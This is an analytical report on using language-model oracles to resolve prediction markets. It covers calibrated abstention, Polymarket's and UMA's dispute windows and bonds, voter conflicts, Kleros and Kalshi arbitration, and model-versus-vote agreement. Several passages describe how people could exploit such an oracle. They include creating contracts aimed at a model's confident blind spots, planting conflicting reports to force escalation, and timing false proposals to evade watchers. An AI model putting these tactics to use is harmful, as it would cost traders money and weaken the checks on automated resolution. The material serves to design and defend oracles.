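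One system passes a question to a stronger model when the first model's confidence is low, and declines to answer only if no stronger model is left to try. In a test on chatbot replies with an 80% target, it answered 78% of the questions at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for all of them. An oracle could do the same and pay for a person only when its best model's confidence is also low.

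A low error rate takes many calibration questions to certify. For a 1% error rate at 90% confidence, the model would have to answer 230 questions without a mistake. For 0.1%, it would need about 2,300. The labels also limit what an operator can certify. Jung and colleagues' method guarantees agreement with people, and an oracle calibrated on official resolutions would be guaranteed only to agree with those resolutions. If 2% of them were wrong, an oracle that was always right would disagree with that 2% and fail a test for a 1% error rate.

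When no threshold passes, the procedure in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sends everything to people, which is a sensible default for an oracle that handles payments.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers the average error rate over all answered questions, so an oracle can meet it while doing badly in one category. If 90% of the answered questions are about sports, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are about companies, with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target. An operator can calibrate each category separately, but this requires a few hundred labelled questions per category.

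The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration set. It held under a mild change, when Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from one group of chatbots and tested on replies from another. Real markets can change much more, as the new kinds of contract in Mahrous's Polymarket data show. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on automated decisions under changing conditions, cites recent work showing that such guarantees fail when the data change unless someone verifies them again.

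*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested abstention methods on medical exam questions and school maths problems arranged in deliberately unfavourable orders. A fixed confidence threshold exceeded its error limit in 14 of 16 tests. Conformal risk control, which aims to keep the average error rate below a target, failed in four. Learn Then Test, which is closely related to Jung and colleagues' method, also failed in four, and in its worst case nearly 32% of the answers were wrong.

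The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but in nine of the 16 tests it answered nothing. It also depended on a verifier that could reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An oracle usually gets evidence of a mistake only if someone disputes or audits the answer, so it would detect a rising error rate much later.

People can also deliberately choose questions that the model will get wrong. Suppose that 1% of the calibration questions are of a type that the model always answers confidently and incorrectly, and that it is wrong on 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 2%, so it passes calibration easily. If someone discovers the weakness and creates contracts until a quarter of all questions are of that type, the error rate rises to about 26%. On a service such as Delphi, where users create the markets, that person could also bet on the wrong answers.

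Manipulators could also try to make the oracle abstain. A trader who expects to lose could publish conflicting reports so that the models disagree and a person has to decide. At worst, this delays the trader's loss, while the operator pays for the review. Someone could flood the reviewers with borderline questions, which would lengthen the queue and increase the delay included in *c*.

### What "no answer" does to the money

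An oracle can fail to give a Yes or No for several reasons, and each needs a different response.

| Situation | Appropriate response | Effect on the money |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline hasn't passed or the result isn't out | "Too early" | Nothing moves, and the oracle tries again later |
| The evidence found is insufficient | Escalate | Nothing moves until a person decides |
| The rules don't settle the question | Escalate for a ruling or clarification | Depends on the ruling |
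| The rules call for an even split | "50-50" | Each share pays 50 cents |

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 185,550 Polymarket questions up to the end of November 2025. The system accepts three final values: Yes, No and 50-50. "Too early" is not final, so the contract opens a new request for an answer.

An oracle on Polymarket needs the option to decline because the contract usually submits its request for an answer as soon as the question opens, long before anyone could know the answer. In the newer versions of Polymarket's contracts, the median time between the request and the first proposed answer ranged from about two days to nearly nine. A model that treated every request as ready to resolve would be forecasting, and Nechepurenko would classify its guess as premature even if it later proved right.

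UMA's Truth Bot can return "Too Early", which Kota describes as abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. It would be safer to use separate answers for a question asked too early and one with too little evidence. If the deadline is next week, waiting will solve the problem and does no harm. If the deadline passed a month ago and the search found nothing, the same search may find nothing next week, and a program that keeps replying "Too Early" could hold up the payout indefinitely.

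Vague rules sometimes become clearer if the oracle waits. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications that question creators added to their rules, most of them after the contract had requested an answer but before anyone had proposed one. A model that reads the rules only once, when the question opens, could therefore apply an outdated version. For the contract on the top-ranked AI model, a clarification naming the leaderboard would have helped more than any further searching.

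A 50-50 result moves money between traders even when it is meant only to express doubt. A trader who bought "Yes" at 90 cents would lose 40 cents a share, and one who bought "No" at 10 cents would gain 40. If the question has a true answer, an even split always sends half the money to the wrong side, for a loss of *L*/2. Giving the more likely answer has an expected loss of *pL*, which is no greater than *L*/2 as long as *p* is at most 50%. On average, an unsure model would therefore do less damage by guessing than by splitting the money. It should use 50-50 only when the rules prescribe it, for example for a cancelled match.

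A non-answer is most dangerous when the system records it as "No". If one of Kota's three models fails to respond and the other two disagree, the program returns "No". This never affected the voting results, since all three models answered every question, but a live oracle will have outages. A technical fault could then pay the "No" side, and the recorded answer would look the same as one based on evidence. Defaulting to "No" would also be a poor guess in a sample where 41% of questions resolved "Yes". Returning an error and escalating the question would avoid the problem.

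### Confident, unanimous and wrong

In Kota's data, escalating every split vote and every less confident answer would have sent 191 of the 203 wrong answers to a person. The reviewers would also have had to check 435 correct answers, a little over two for each error caught. The other 12 errors would have gone through because the models agreed and were confident.

A stricter threshold may not remove every wrong answer. Kota gives two figures for the voting system's accuracy on the 10% of questions with the highest scores, 100% and 99.15%. The lower figure would mean one error among about 119 of these answers. Errors may also become harder to detect from disagreement between models as the models improve, since Kim and colleagues found that better models' mistakes overlap more.

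Checking the evidence instead of the model's confidence might still catch some of these errors. In the S&P 500 question, every source predated the relevant period. A simple program could have compared the dates and forced an abstention, however confident the models were. It could also require a direct source, such as the official sanctions list, before accepting a "No" on whether a name appears there. Such rules work only for problems the designer has foreseen.

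An operator could also have people review a random sample of the confident answers. At Kota's error rate and $100 a review, this would cost about $4,700 for each error in the sample, so it is an expensive way to correct mistakes. It is more useful for detecting changes in the error rate, which the confidence scores may not reveal. The oracle would still propose the confident errors outside the sample, and they would be stopped only if someone outside the oracle noticed them in time.

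## What does a dispute window catch, and what does the wait cost?

On Polymarket, outsiders usually have two hours to notice a wrong answer and challenge it, and the winners wait for their money in the meantime.

### From proposal to vote

A proposer typically posts a $750 bond. According to Polymarket, anyone then has two hours to challenge the answer. If nobody does, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.

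A challenger has to post a bond of the same size. After the first dispute, the contract resubmits the question, somebody proposes a new answer, and another two-hour window opens. UMA's voters still rule on the first dispute, but the market doesn't use their ruling, which affects only the bonds (OpenZeppelin, *UMA OOReporter Audit*, 2026). A pointless first objection may therefore delay the payout by hours instead of days.

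If someone also disputes the second answer, as happened in the Strategy market, a debate of 24 to 48 hours follows on the chat platform Discord. UMA token holders then have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. A dispute must be at least four hours old to enter a voting round, so one filed shortly before midnight UTC waits for the next round.

| Route | Bonds posted | Time from first proposal to resolution |
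|---|---|---|
| No dispute | $750 | About 2 hours |
| One dispute | $2,250 | Two windows, plus the wait for a new proposal |
| Two disputes | $3,000 | 4 to 6 days |

Polymarket says a disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. The debate and the vote take three or four of those days. In June 2025 UMA gave a shorter range, 28 to 96 hours.

### The challenger's calculation

Suppose a challenger has a chance *q* of winning, gains a reward *R* by winning, loses the bond *B* by losing, and spends *m* on checking the answer. A dispute is worthwhile when

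*qR* > (1 − *q*)*B* + *m*.

A successful challenger earns $250 from the proposer's $750 bond. UMA keeps the first $250 as a "final fee" and gives the winner half of the remaining $500. PolymarketGuide's *Understanding the Dispute Process*, part of an independent handbook, also gives the reward as $250, but Polymarket's *Resolution* says the challenger receives half of the proposer's bond, which would be $375. Leaving out *m*, a challenger needs *q* to be above $750 / $1,000, or 75%. A $375 reward would lower that threshold to two thirds.

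The winner gets only part of the loser's bond, because getting all of it would let a dishonest proposer escape punishment. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* describes how a proposer who sees a challenge coming could dispute their own answer first. Under Polymarket's terms, doing so still costs the proposer $500.

In June 2025 UMA's staff proposed doubling the final fee to $500 to discourage careless proposals and disputes. If Polymarket had left its own part of the bond unchanged, a challenger would have risked $1,000 to win the same $250, and would have needed to be 80% sure of winning to break even, so the increase would have discouraged some correct challenges too. UMA's *Approved Collateral Types* still lists a final fee of $250 for USDC, a widely used dollar token, so the proposal doesn't seem to have taken effect.

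Most challengers can't be disputing for the reward. In May 2025, by UMA's count, 1.0% of proposals were disputed successfully and 0.8% unsuccessfully, so challengers won about 56% of the time. At that rate, a challenger on Polymarket's terms would lose an average of $194 per dispute. Some challengers presumably misjudged their chances, and others must have had money in the market.

A trader whose shares will pay *N* dollars if the challenge succeeds, and nothing otherwise, needs only a *B* / (*B* + *R* + *N*) chance of winning to break even, again leaving out *m*. That is 12.5% with $5,000 at stake and 68% with $100. The same formula applies to a trader who would profit from a false answer, so someone who stands to gain $50,000 from one could sensibly risk $750 for a 1.5% chance of winning the vote.

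Small traders often can't take part in disputes. One man whom The Wall Street Journal interviewed about a disputed market had bet $567, less than the bond. Traders also have a reason to wait for someone else to put up the money, because a dispute benefits everyone on the same side.

### Why silence is weak evidence

UMA (2025) cites the 98.2% of answers that go undisputed as evidence of a "remarkable track record" for its human participants, but that share includes any mistakes nobody noticed.

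An undisputed answer is more likely to be correct when people catch more of the errors. If a proposer is wrong with probability *p*, watchers catch a share *d* of the errors, and nobody disputes correct answers, the chance that an undisputed answer is wrong is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, this is 0.5% if watchers catch nine errors in ten, 2.6% if they catch half, and 5% if nobody checks. There seems to be no published measurement of *d* for any oracle.

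Some errors get past the dispute window. For example, a Polymarket market on a baseball game between the Astros and the Dodgers resolved wrongly. PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process*, part of a case study of that market, lists four places where a trader could learn of a proposed resolution. Polymarket's Discord channel posts alerts but doesn't link to the page for disputing proposals. The market's page has a dispute button, but it is in the rules section, where most users overlook it.

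ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the UMA Sports Oracle Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a flaw that made some answers impossible to dispute. The software added text to a question when someone disputed its answer, and if the question was between 8,067 and 8,139 bytes long, the dispute failed. Anyone could still propose an answer to such a question, so a false answer would have become final however many people objected. The auditors found the flaw while reviewing Polymarket's code, and it has since been fixed with UMA's help.

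Looking for errors pays badly when they are rare. A watcher who recognises every error earns, on average, $250 times the error rate for each answer checked. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, that is $12.50, just under the $13 that 13 minutes of checking cost in the earlier example. At a 1% error rate, it is $2.50. Only the first challenger gets the reward, so competition lowers these earnings.

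A better model can therefore get worse supervision. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and watchers catch 90% of its errors. Then 0.5% of its answers are undetected errors. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, but watchers check less and catch only 40% of errors, undetected errors rise to 0.6% of answers. Traders would still check markets in which they hold large positions, so the neglect would mostly affect markets where positions are small. An operator could counter it by paying people for each check, whether or not they find an error.

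### What disputes are about

The published dispute rates look inconsistent, mainly because they count different things at different times.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Proposals that someone disputed | May 2025 |
| About 0.4% | Proposals disputed for reasons other than timing | June 2025 |
| About 1.3% | UMA's overall dispute rate | August 2025 |
| 0.2% | Polymarket contracts that triggered a vote | May 2026 |

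UMA reached the 0.4% by leaving out disputes over proposals made too early, which it said were more than 80% of all disputes. The 0.2% comes from a Polymarket spokeswoman quoted in The Wall Street Journal. It counts contracts instead of proposals, and it may leave out disputes that ended when a second proposal went unchallenged. If it covers every contract on the site, it also includes bets on price feeds, which never go to UMA. By the time she was quoted, UMA had also restricted who could propose. By another count, traders disputed 0.4% of the contracts in Wen and colleagues' data.

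Even a low dispute rate can leave many disputes to resolve. Traders had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket bets in 2026 by May, more than in all of 2025.

The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the breakdown that UMA published in the same month. Of the 1.8% of proposals disputed in May 2025, voters found half (0.9% of all proposals) to be too early and another 0.1% wrong for some other reason. They rejected the remaining disputes, so nine in ten successful disputes were about timing. Perhaps the 80% includes complaints about timing that voters rejected, or covers a longer period.

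So the window stopped an answer for being wrong, rather than just early, about once in every 1,000 proposals. Some of the early answers would also have turned out wrong, such as a "No" proposed before the deadline for an event that then happened. But many were correct. UMA gives the example of a sports result proposed three minutes before the end of the game. The two-hour window would still have been open long after the game ended, so the dispute changes only the date of the payout.

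Such disputes can tie up more money than the market is worth. In July 2025, Denny Hamlin crossed the line first in a NASCAR race, and one minute later a trader proposed answers to 40 contracts, one for each driver. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports that other users disputed all 40 about an hour and a half later because the trader hadn't waited for the post-race inspection. The inspection confirmed Hamlin's win, but by then the two sides had posted $60,000 in bonds over a market worth about $10,000. In what appears to be the same affair, two proposers lost 43 bonds between them, a total of $32,250, according to PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle*.

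A model that reads only the written rules would make this kind of mistake. PolymarketGuide gives the example of a contract on the day's highest temperature at New York's LaGuardia Airport. Proposers might think they can safely answer at 12:01 a.m. the next day, but by custom they have to wait until the station publishes its next reading after midnight. PolymarketGuide complains in *Who is the Oracle Really For?* (2025) that many such precedents are missing from both the market's rules and UMA's guide to early proposals. A designer could give the model a list of past rulings or make it wait longer than the rules require.

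Votes are expensive even when the answer is obvious. UMA reported that 98% of them ended with more than 90% agreement. It refunds the fees voters pay to record their votes on the blockchain, which averaged $584 per vote in 2025. Under Polymarket's terms, it keeps $500 of the loser's bond, so on average the fees alone exceeded what it earned from a dispute. Voters had to consider an average of six questions per round and sometimes more than 20, and UMA worried that they would spend less time on each.

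### Restricting who may propose

In August 2025 UMA introduced a system that lets Polymarket accept proposals only from approved addresses, though anyone can still dispute them. PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist* says that most Polymarket markets now use the approved list, although Polymarket describes proposing as open to everyone.

UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reports that 37 addresses qualified for the first list of managed proposers, which required at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. These addresses had made 96% of all proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Many of the errors came from newcomers. The reward for catching errors led to some of them, because people talked newcomers into proposing and then disputed their answers to collect the reward.

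By these figures, the other addresses made 4% of the proposals but about two thirds of the errors. If approved proposers had answered those questions with their usual accuracy, errors would have fallen by about 65%. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports a similar drop, with 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month of enforcement, which began on 5 September, than in August. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the questions. UMA also presumably counts undisputed answers as correct, so its accuracy figures would leave out errors that nobody noticed.

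UMA soon relaxed the test to cover more markets quickly. An address now needs only five proposals in six months, still with more than 95% right, and by November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses. Under either test, an address with the minimum number of proposals needs a perfect record. A proposer who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, but a 59% chance of getting five. UMA rechecks the records every month, which should remove some proposers who were just lucky.

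Critics objected to letting only a few addresses make proposals. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that these addresses included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA. One critic cited by PolymarketGuide argued that the weak point was checking proposals, not making them, and that most approved addresses were bots anyway. The whitelist does not bring in more checkers, and it may even reduce their number, because at a 0.3% error rate a checker earns 75 cents per answer.

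Bonds set a stricter standard for a model than the approved list does. A proposer earns $2 to $5 for an undisputed answer and $250 when someone wrongly disputes a correct one. At the May 2025 rate of such disputes, the $250 payments add an average of about $2 per proposal. An error costs $750, so a proposer has to be right more than 99% of the time to make money. A model that answered everything with 95% accuracy would lose an average of about $30 or more per answer.

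Truth Bot's results in June 2025 suggest which subjects such a model could handle without losing money. At the time it only published recommendations and had no money at risk. It was right on about 78% of more than 3,000 markets, and on 95% of those that resolved "Yes" or "No". UMA reported 99.3% accuracy on sports and asset prices, which is about the level at which a proposer breaks even. A model with this record would have had to leave most other subjects to people.

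### How long should the window be?

UMA says that its customers set windows of between two hours and two days. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a proposed answer is wrong with probability *p*, that a wrong answer sends *L* dollars to the wrong side, and that each hour of waiting costs *k* dollars. Watchers notice errors at a steady rate *λ*, so the share still unnoticed after *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). The expected cost of a window of *t* hours is

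*kt* + *pL* e^(−*λt*).

The best window is the point where one more hour costs as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives *k* = *λpL* e^(−*λt*), and therefore

*t* = ln(*λpL* / *k*) / *λ*.

If *λpL* is smaller than *k*, even the first moment of waiting costs more than it saves, and the best window is zero.

Suppose a contract has *L* = $1 million, a 10% chance of error and *λ* = 0.5 per hour, which means watchers find half of the errors within about 83 minutes. If the only cost of waiting is interest at 5% a year, *k* is $5.71 per hour and the best window is about 18 hours. If each hour of delay costs $1,000, perhaps because a business can't reopen until an insurer pays, the best window is about 8 hours.

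With these numbers, a two-hour window would leave 37% of the errors in place, for an expected loss of about $36,800. Waiting another 16 hours would remove nearly all of that loss and cost $92 in interest. A five-day vote would cost $685 in interest, less than one bond.

The table shows how the best window changes with the speed of detection.

| Watchers find half of the errors within | Best window, interest only | Best window, $1,000 per hour |
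|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 75 hours | 23 hours |
| 83 minutes | 18 hours | 8 hours |
| 21 minutes | 5 hours | 2.6 hours |

The error rate matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Lowering it from 10% to the 0.3% of UMA's approved proposers shortens the 18-hour window only to 11 hours. At that error rate, and with interest as the only cost, a two-hour window is best if watchers find half of the errors within about 11 minutes. That speed is plausible for a football score, but much less so for a question about a treaty's wording. Assuming a steady detection rate is also a simplification, since fewer people are watching at 3 a.m.

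### Do larger contracts need longer windows?

UMA advises a longer window when more money is at stake. In the illustration, the stake doesn't affect the best window if the cost of waiting is interest on the stake. A larger contract loses more from an error, but it also ties up more money. At an hourly interest rate *r*, *k* = *rL*, so the stake cancels and the best window is ln(*λp* / *r*) / *λ* whatever the contract's size. Size does matter if the delay has a fixed cost. At $1,000 per hour for any stake, a $10 million contract would need about 12 hours instead of 8, and a $10,000 contract shouldn't wait at all.

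Larger stakes also change how people behave. A large market draws more watchers, and faster detection shortens the best window, as the table shows.

Manipulators make a longer window necessary. If they doubled the error rate from 10% to 20%, the 18-hour window would grow by only about an hour and a half. They can do more harm by avoiding attention, for example by proposing answers at night or filing many false ones at once, because halving the speed of detection would lengthen the window from 18 hours to about 34.

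The length of the window also affects whether an attack is worth trying. An attacker who proposes a false answer loses $750 if someone catches it. With a two-hour window and *λ* = 0.5, the attack succeeds 37% of the time and is profitable on average for anyone who stands to gain more than about $1,300. With the 18-hour window, the gain would have to exceed $6.6 million. Deterring an attack worth $1 million while keeping the two-hour window would take a bond of about $582,000. Challengers have to match the bond, so very few people could then dispute an answer. The standard bond is tiny compared with the markets it protects. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes one of the largest. Limiting proposals to approved proposers reduces this danger because a stranger can no longer submit the false answer.

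Insurance is UMA's standard example of a case for a long dispute window. Payouts are large and rare, they take thought to check, and in UMA's view a delay of a day or more "will not seriously inconvenience users". The delay may still be a serious problem for someone who needs the money to repair a flooded house. UMA also describes a way to spare such people the wait. On Across, a service for moving money between blockchains, an intermediary pays the user almost at once, then waits several hours for the oracle to approve its reimbursement. An insurer could similarly advance a payment while the oracle's answer was still open to dispute, if it was willing to bear the loss when the answer was wrong.

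### Errors nobody notices and disputes meant to delay

The illustration so far assumes that watchers would eventually find every error. If they would never notice a share *u* of them, the expected cost becomes

*kt* + *pL*(*u* + (1 − *u*) e^(−*λt*)).

With *u* = 20%, the best window in the first example is only 27 minutes shorter, but an expected loss of $20,000 remains however long everyone waits. Waiting would not catch an error caused by a false report that every watcher believes, or one in a private insurance claim whose evidence outsiders can't see. For such errors, a designer has to spend the money on better sources or an independent inspection. By contrast, anyone who had seen the announcement would have recognised the Glen Powell error at once.

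Some people dispute answers they know are correct. UMA lists traders who make disputes "to affect betting odds" among the causes of its workload. Suppose a trader holds 100,000 losing shares that are about to become worthless. If a dispute creates enough doubt to raise their price to one cent, the trader can sell them for $1,000 and make $250 after losing the $750 bond. A second dispute costs another $750 and can delay settlement by several more days.

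A longer window gives such traders more time to act, though a determined one needs only a few minutes. In May 2025, unsuccessful disputes affected 0.8% of proposals, or roughly 0.4% for each hour of a two-hour window. If all of these disputes had been attempts to delay and each had added five days, an hour of waiting would have cost 48% more than the interest alone. The best window in the first example would then fall from about 18 hours to 17. This calculation overstates the effect, because some of the challengers were honestly mistaken and a single dispute often only restarts the two-hour window.

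A larger bond would deter traders with small positions from delaying a result, but it would also keep out honest challengers with little money, and a trader with a large enough position would still pay it. OpenZeppelin adds that the contracts it audited don't limit how long a question can stay open. If voters keep ruling that answers were submitted too early, or the authorised account never finalises the result, traders' money stays locked until a system operator intervenes.

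## Who settles a disputed answer, and how reliable are they?

Sending a disputed answer to people improves it only if they are right more often than the oracle. On Polymarket, holders of UMA's tokens decide. Kalshi's own staff decide disputes there. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, picks jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens.

| | UMA | Kleros | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
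| Who decides | Anyone who deposits UMA tokens, with votes in proportion to tokens | A small panel, drawn by lot | The company's markets team |
| What they gain or lose | New tokens for taking part, a penalty for voting with the minority or not voting | Fees for voting with the majority, lost tokens for voting against it | Staff have no deposit at risk, but the company may face complaints and refunds |
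| How long it takes | Four to six days on Polymarket, or longer if the vote is inconclusive | Each Kleros court sets its own periods, and appeals add more | There is no voting period |
| Appeal | No regular appeal, though Polymarket has occasionally overruled a vote | To a larger panel, for a fee | A committee of the board can make a binding decision |

### How UMA's voters reach a decision

To vote, a holder must deposit, or stake, tokens with UMA. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which documents the voting system, gives two conditions for a valid result. At least 5 million tokens must take part, and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. A vote that misses either condition rolls over to another round. The 65% is a share of all staked tokens, including those whose owners don't vote, so if the owners of 80% of staked tokens vote, about 81% of their votes have to agree.

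Under UMA's *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0*, voters share newly issued tokens in proportion to their stake and lose part of that stake if they vote wrongly or fail to vote. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* projected an average return of 28% to 32% a year, assuming 18 to 20 million tokens would be voting.

UMA counts a vote as wrong if it differs from the winning answer, so a voter does best by predicting what the other voters will choose. An answer that people settle on without consulting one another is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. UMA's design relies on the true answer being the Schelling point. This works well for a football score that everyone can look up. When the evidence is thin or the rules are vague, voters may settle on a past ruling, a statement from Polymarket or the known opinion of a large holder. UMA's secret ballot makes it harder to copy other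 voters, but the debate on Discord before the vote is open.

The pressure to agree may help explain the result of the Ukraine minerals market. The large holder who pushed for "Yes" had more than a quarter of the tokens but could not have won alone. A simple majority would have required almost as many votes again from other people, and the 65% rule could have required many more. Some of those voters may have been allies, and others may have followed the large holder to avoid the penalty.

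### Voters who also bet

A May 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis of the previous year's UMA voting records linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. The ten largest wallets usually held more than half of the votes. Most voters are anonymous, and nothing prevents them from voting on disputes that affect their own bets.

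James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the newspaper that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a few traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame.

The Journal's figures show that voters often have conflicts of interest, but not how often those conflicts changed a result. A voter with a stake in the outcome might hold too few tokens to change it, and the article doesn't say how many of the ten largest wallets had bets on the disputes they voted on. But the first two figures are probably too low, because voters can bet through accounts that nobody can trace to them.

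Gensyn, citing the same investigation, adds that nine wallets hold nearly half of the voting power and have been on the winning side of almost every dispute. Their winning record is weaker evidence of control than it sounds. By UMA's count, 98% of votes end with more than 90% agreement, so most voters are nearly always on the winning side.

With that level of agreement, the large holders don't seem to be deciding the results, provided the smaller voters make up their own minds. Suppose 90% of votes favour one answer, and wallets with half of all the votes are on that side. Without those wallets, 80% of the remaining votes would still favour the same answer. But the penalty gives smaller voters a reason to follow the large ones.

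UMA.rocks, a startup that lets holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a committee, accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes. In April 2026 it dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations of earlier market manipulation. He denied manipulating markets but told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes in which he voted. He defended this by arguing that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a question, while bettors have a reason to research it.

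He may be right about the effort, since the expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues spent an average of 13 minutes on each. But a bettor who holds "Yes" shares gains from finding arguments for "Yes", and faces no penalty if a false "Yes" wins.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements. In October, The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reported that the company's new contracts can connect to UMA, Chainlink and other data sources, with new markets tentatively due to switch on 2 November. That would make it easier to stop using UMA for some questions. Somebody would still have to settle disputes over vaguely worded contracts, because a data feed can't interpret them.

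### Jurors drawn by lot

Kleros makes it harder for bettors to judge their own cases because it draws jurors at random from people who have staked tokens, though those who stake more are more likely to be drawn. A first panel often has three jurors. Those who vote with the majority share the fees and the tokens that the minority loses, so Kleros, like UMA, rewards agreement rather than truth. The losing party can pay to appeal to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so panels grow from 3 to 7 to 15 and so on.

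A small panel costs less than a vote of all token holders, but its decision depends partly on the luck of who is drawn. If a manipulator owns a quarter of the staked tokens, the chance of filling a majority of the seats is about 16% on a panel of three, 7% on a panel of seven and 2% on a panel of fifteen. Appeals to larger panels therefore protect well against an unlucky draw, provided someone on the honest side can afford them. But they help a manipulator who owns 60% of the tokens, whose chance of a majority rises from 65% on a panel of three to 79% on a panel of fifteen.

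### A company that judges its own markets

Traders can send Kalshi's markets team a "Request to Settle", but this is only a suggestion, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. If an outcome is ambiguous or disputed, the board's Outcome Review Committee can make a binding decision. Kalshi's rulebook (2025) also has a rule on voting by board members with an interest in the matter, while UMA has no equivalent rule for its voters.

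The company can make mistakes too, and traders have limited means to challenge them. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* describes how Kalshi wrongly settled markets on how many games NFL teams would win. It first offered the rightful winners only their stakes back. The article's author posted screenshots of the offer, which drew more than a million views, and Kalshi then paid the winners in full. Traders with small, unremarkable losses can't count on publicity to get a mistake corrected.

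The case also shows an advantage of having a company in charge. Kalshi could pay the right people after the first settlement had gone wrong, which a smart contract can't do. But each correction may cost the company money, which gives it a reason not to admit a mistake.

Kalshi can also settle a contract at the last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve, an option UMA's voters lack. Unlike a 50-50 split, this pays traders what their shares were worth just before trading stopped. But a manipulator who expected such a ruling could try to move the last price, and a trader who was right still receives less than $1 a share.

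Kalshi settled a contract about Iran at the last price before the death of the person it concerned, citing an existing exception in the market's rules. The market had drawn about $21.7 million in trading. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that on 2 March 2026 Kalshi filed an amendment that adds the exception to its general rulebook. The amendment also lets the Outcome Review Committee set a fair value if necessary. Traders in future markets will know the rule in advance, but not what value the committee would consider fair.

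### When the wording is in dispute

The hardest cases for arbitrators often involve facts that everyone agrees on. In the market on whether President Zelenskyy would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, both sides had seen the same photographs. Proposers submitted both "Yes" and "No", others disputed both answers, and the voters chose "No".

According to Gensyn, the argument for "No" was that UMA had once ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. (Gensyn dates the photographs to 24 July, after the market's period had ended, but presumably means June.) Following precedent treats similar cases alike, which is a sensible aim when there is no fact to discover, but it was less fair to traders who had read the market's rules and did not know of the earlier ruling. Wen and colleagues report that losing traders complained of centralised control and subjective judgement, and that UMA's co-founder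 Hart Lambur rejected claims of manipulation.

A similar question arose when Israel agreed a truce with the Lebanese government. Polymarket traders had bet on a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, the militant group based in Lebanon, and disagreed over whether the agreement counted. The Journal reports that 87% of the votes were in favor of counting it.

In the Strategy market, Polymarket published a clarification that required confirmation of the bitcoin sale by the deadline, and the market resolved "No". Crypto Valley Journal reports that the price of "Yes" fell below one cent after the dispute escalated but before voting ended. Traders evidently thought the result was already decided. They may have expected voters to follow the clarification, since Polymarket tells voters to consider such updates.

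Polymarket also promises that a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Two traders who held "Yes" shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, argue that this one did. They sued in a New York state court on 3 July 2026, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, naming defendants including two Polymarket companies, Coplan and the head of marketing. They say that Strategy's regulatory filings were the market's designated source and that the filing showed a sale by the deadline. They accuse Polymarket of breach of contract and deceptive practices, among other things, and want damages including the $1 a share they say it owes them.

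The suit also disputes that UMA decides the outcomes. ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* summarises the argument that Polymarket wrote the rules, ran the interface, issued the clarification, kept trading open afterwards and accepted the result. The court may therefore have to decide how much control a platform can keep while leaving the final vote to others. It does not seem to have ruled yet, and the allegations are unproven.

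If the traders win, courts will become another level of appeal above the token vote. They would be far too slow to stop a payout, but the threat of damages could make a platform more careful about changing the rules late.

### Can a model do the arbitrators' job?

Wen and colleagues compared five models to test whether a model could replace the vote. They kept the 259 disputed markets whose status history ended in a resolution, and told each model to apply Polymarket's official rules. The table gives the full results.

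| Model | Markets that matched the resolution, out of 259 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 231 | 89.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 203 | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 185 | 71.4% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models could assist human arbitrators, rather than replace them, by providing consistent reasoning that others can check. The results support a narrower claim than the abstract makes, because many of the 259 markets may never have gone to a vote. The paper gives "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history. On Polymarket, that sequence means someone challenged the first answer and nobody challenged the second, so it stood without a ruling from the token holders. In those cases, the models agreed with whoever proposed the second answer.

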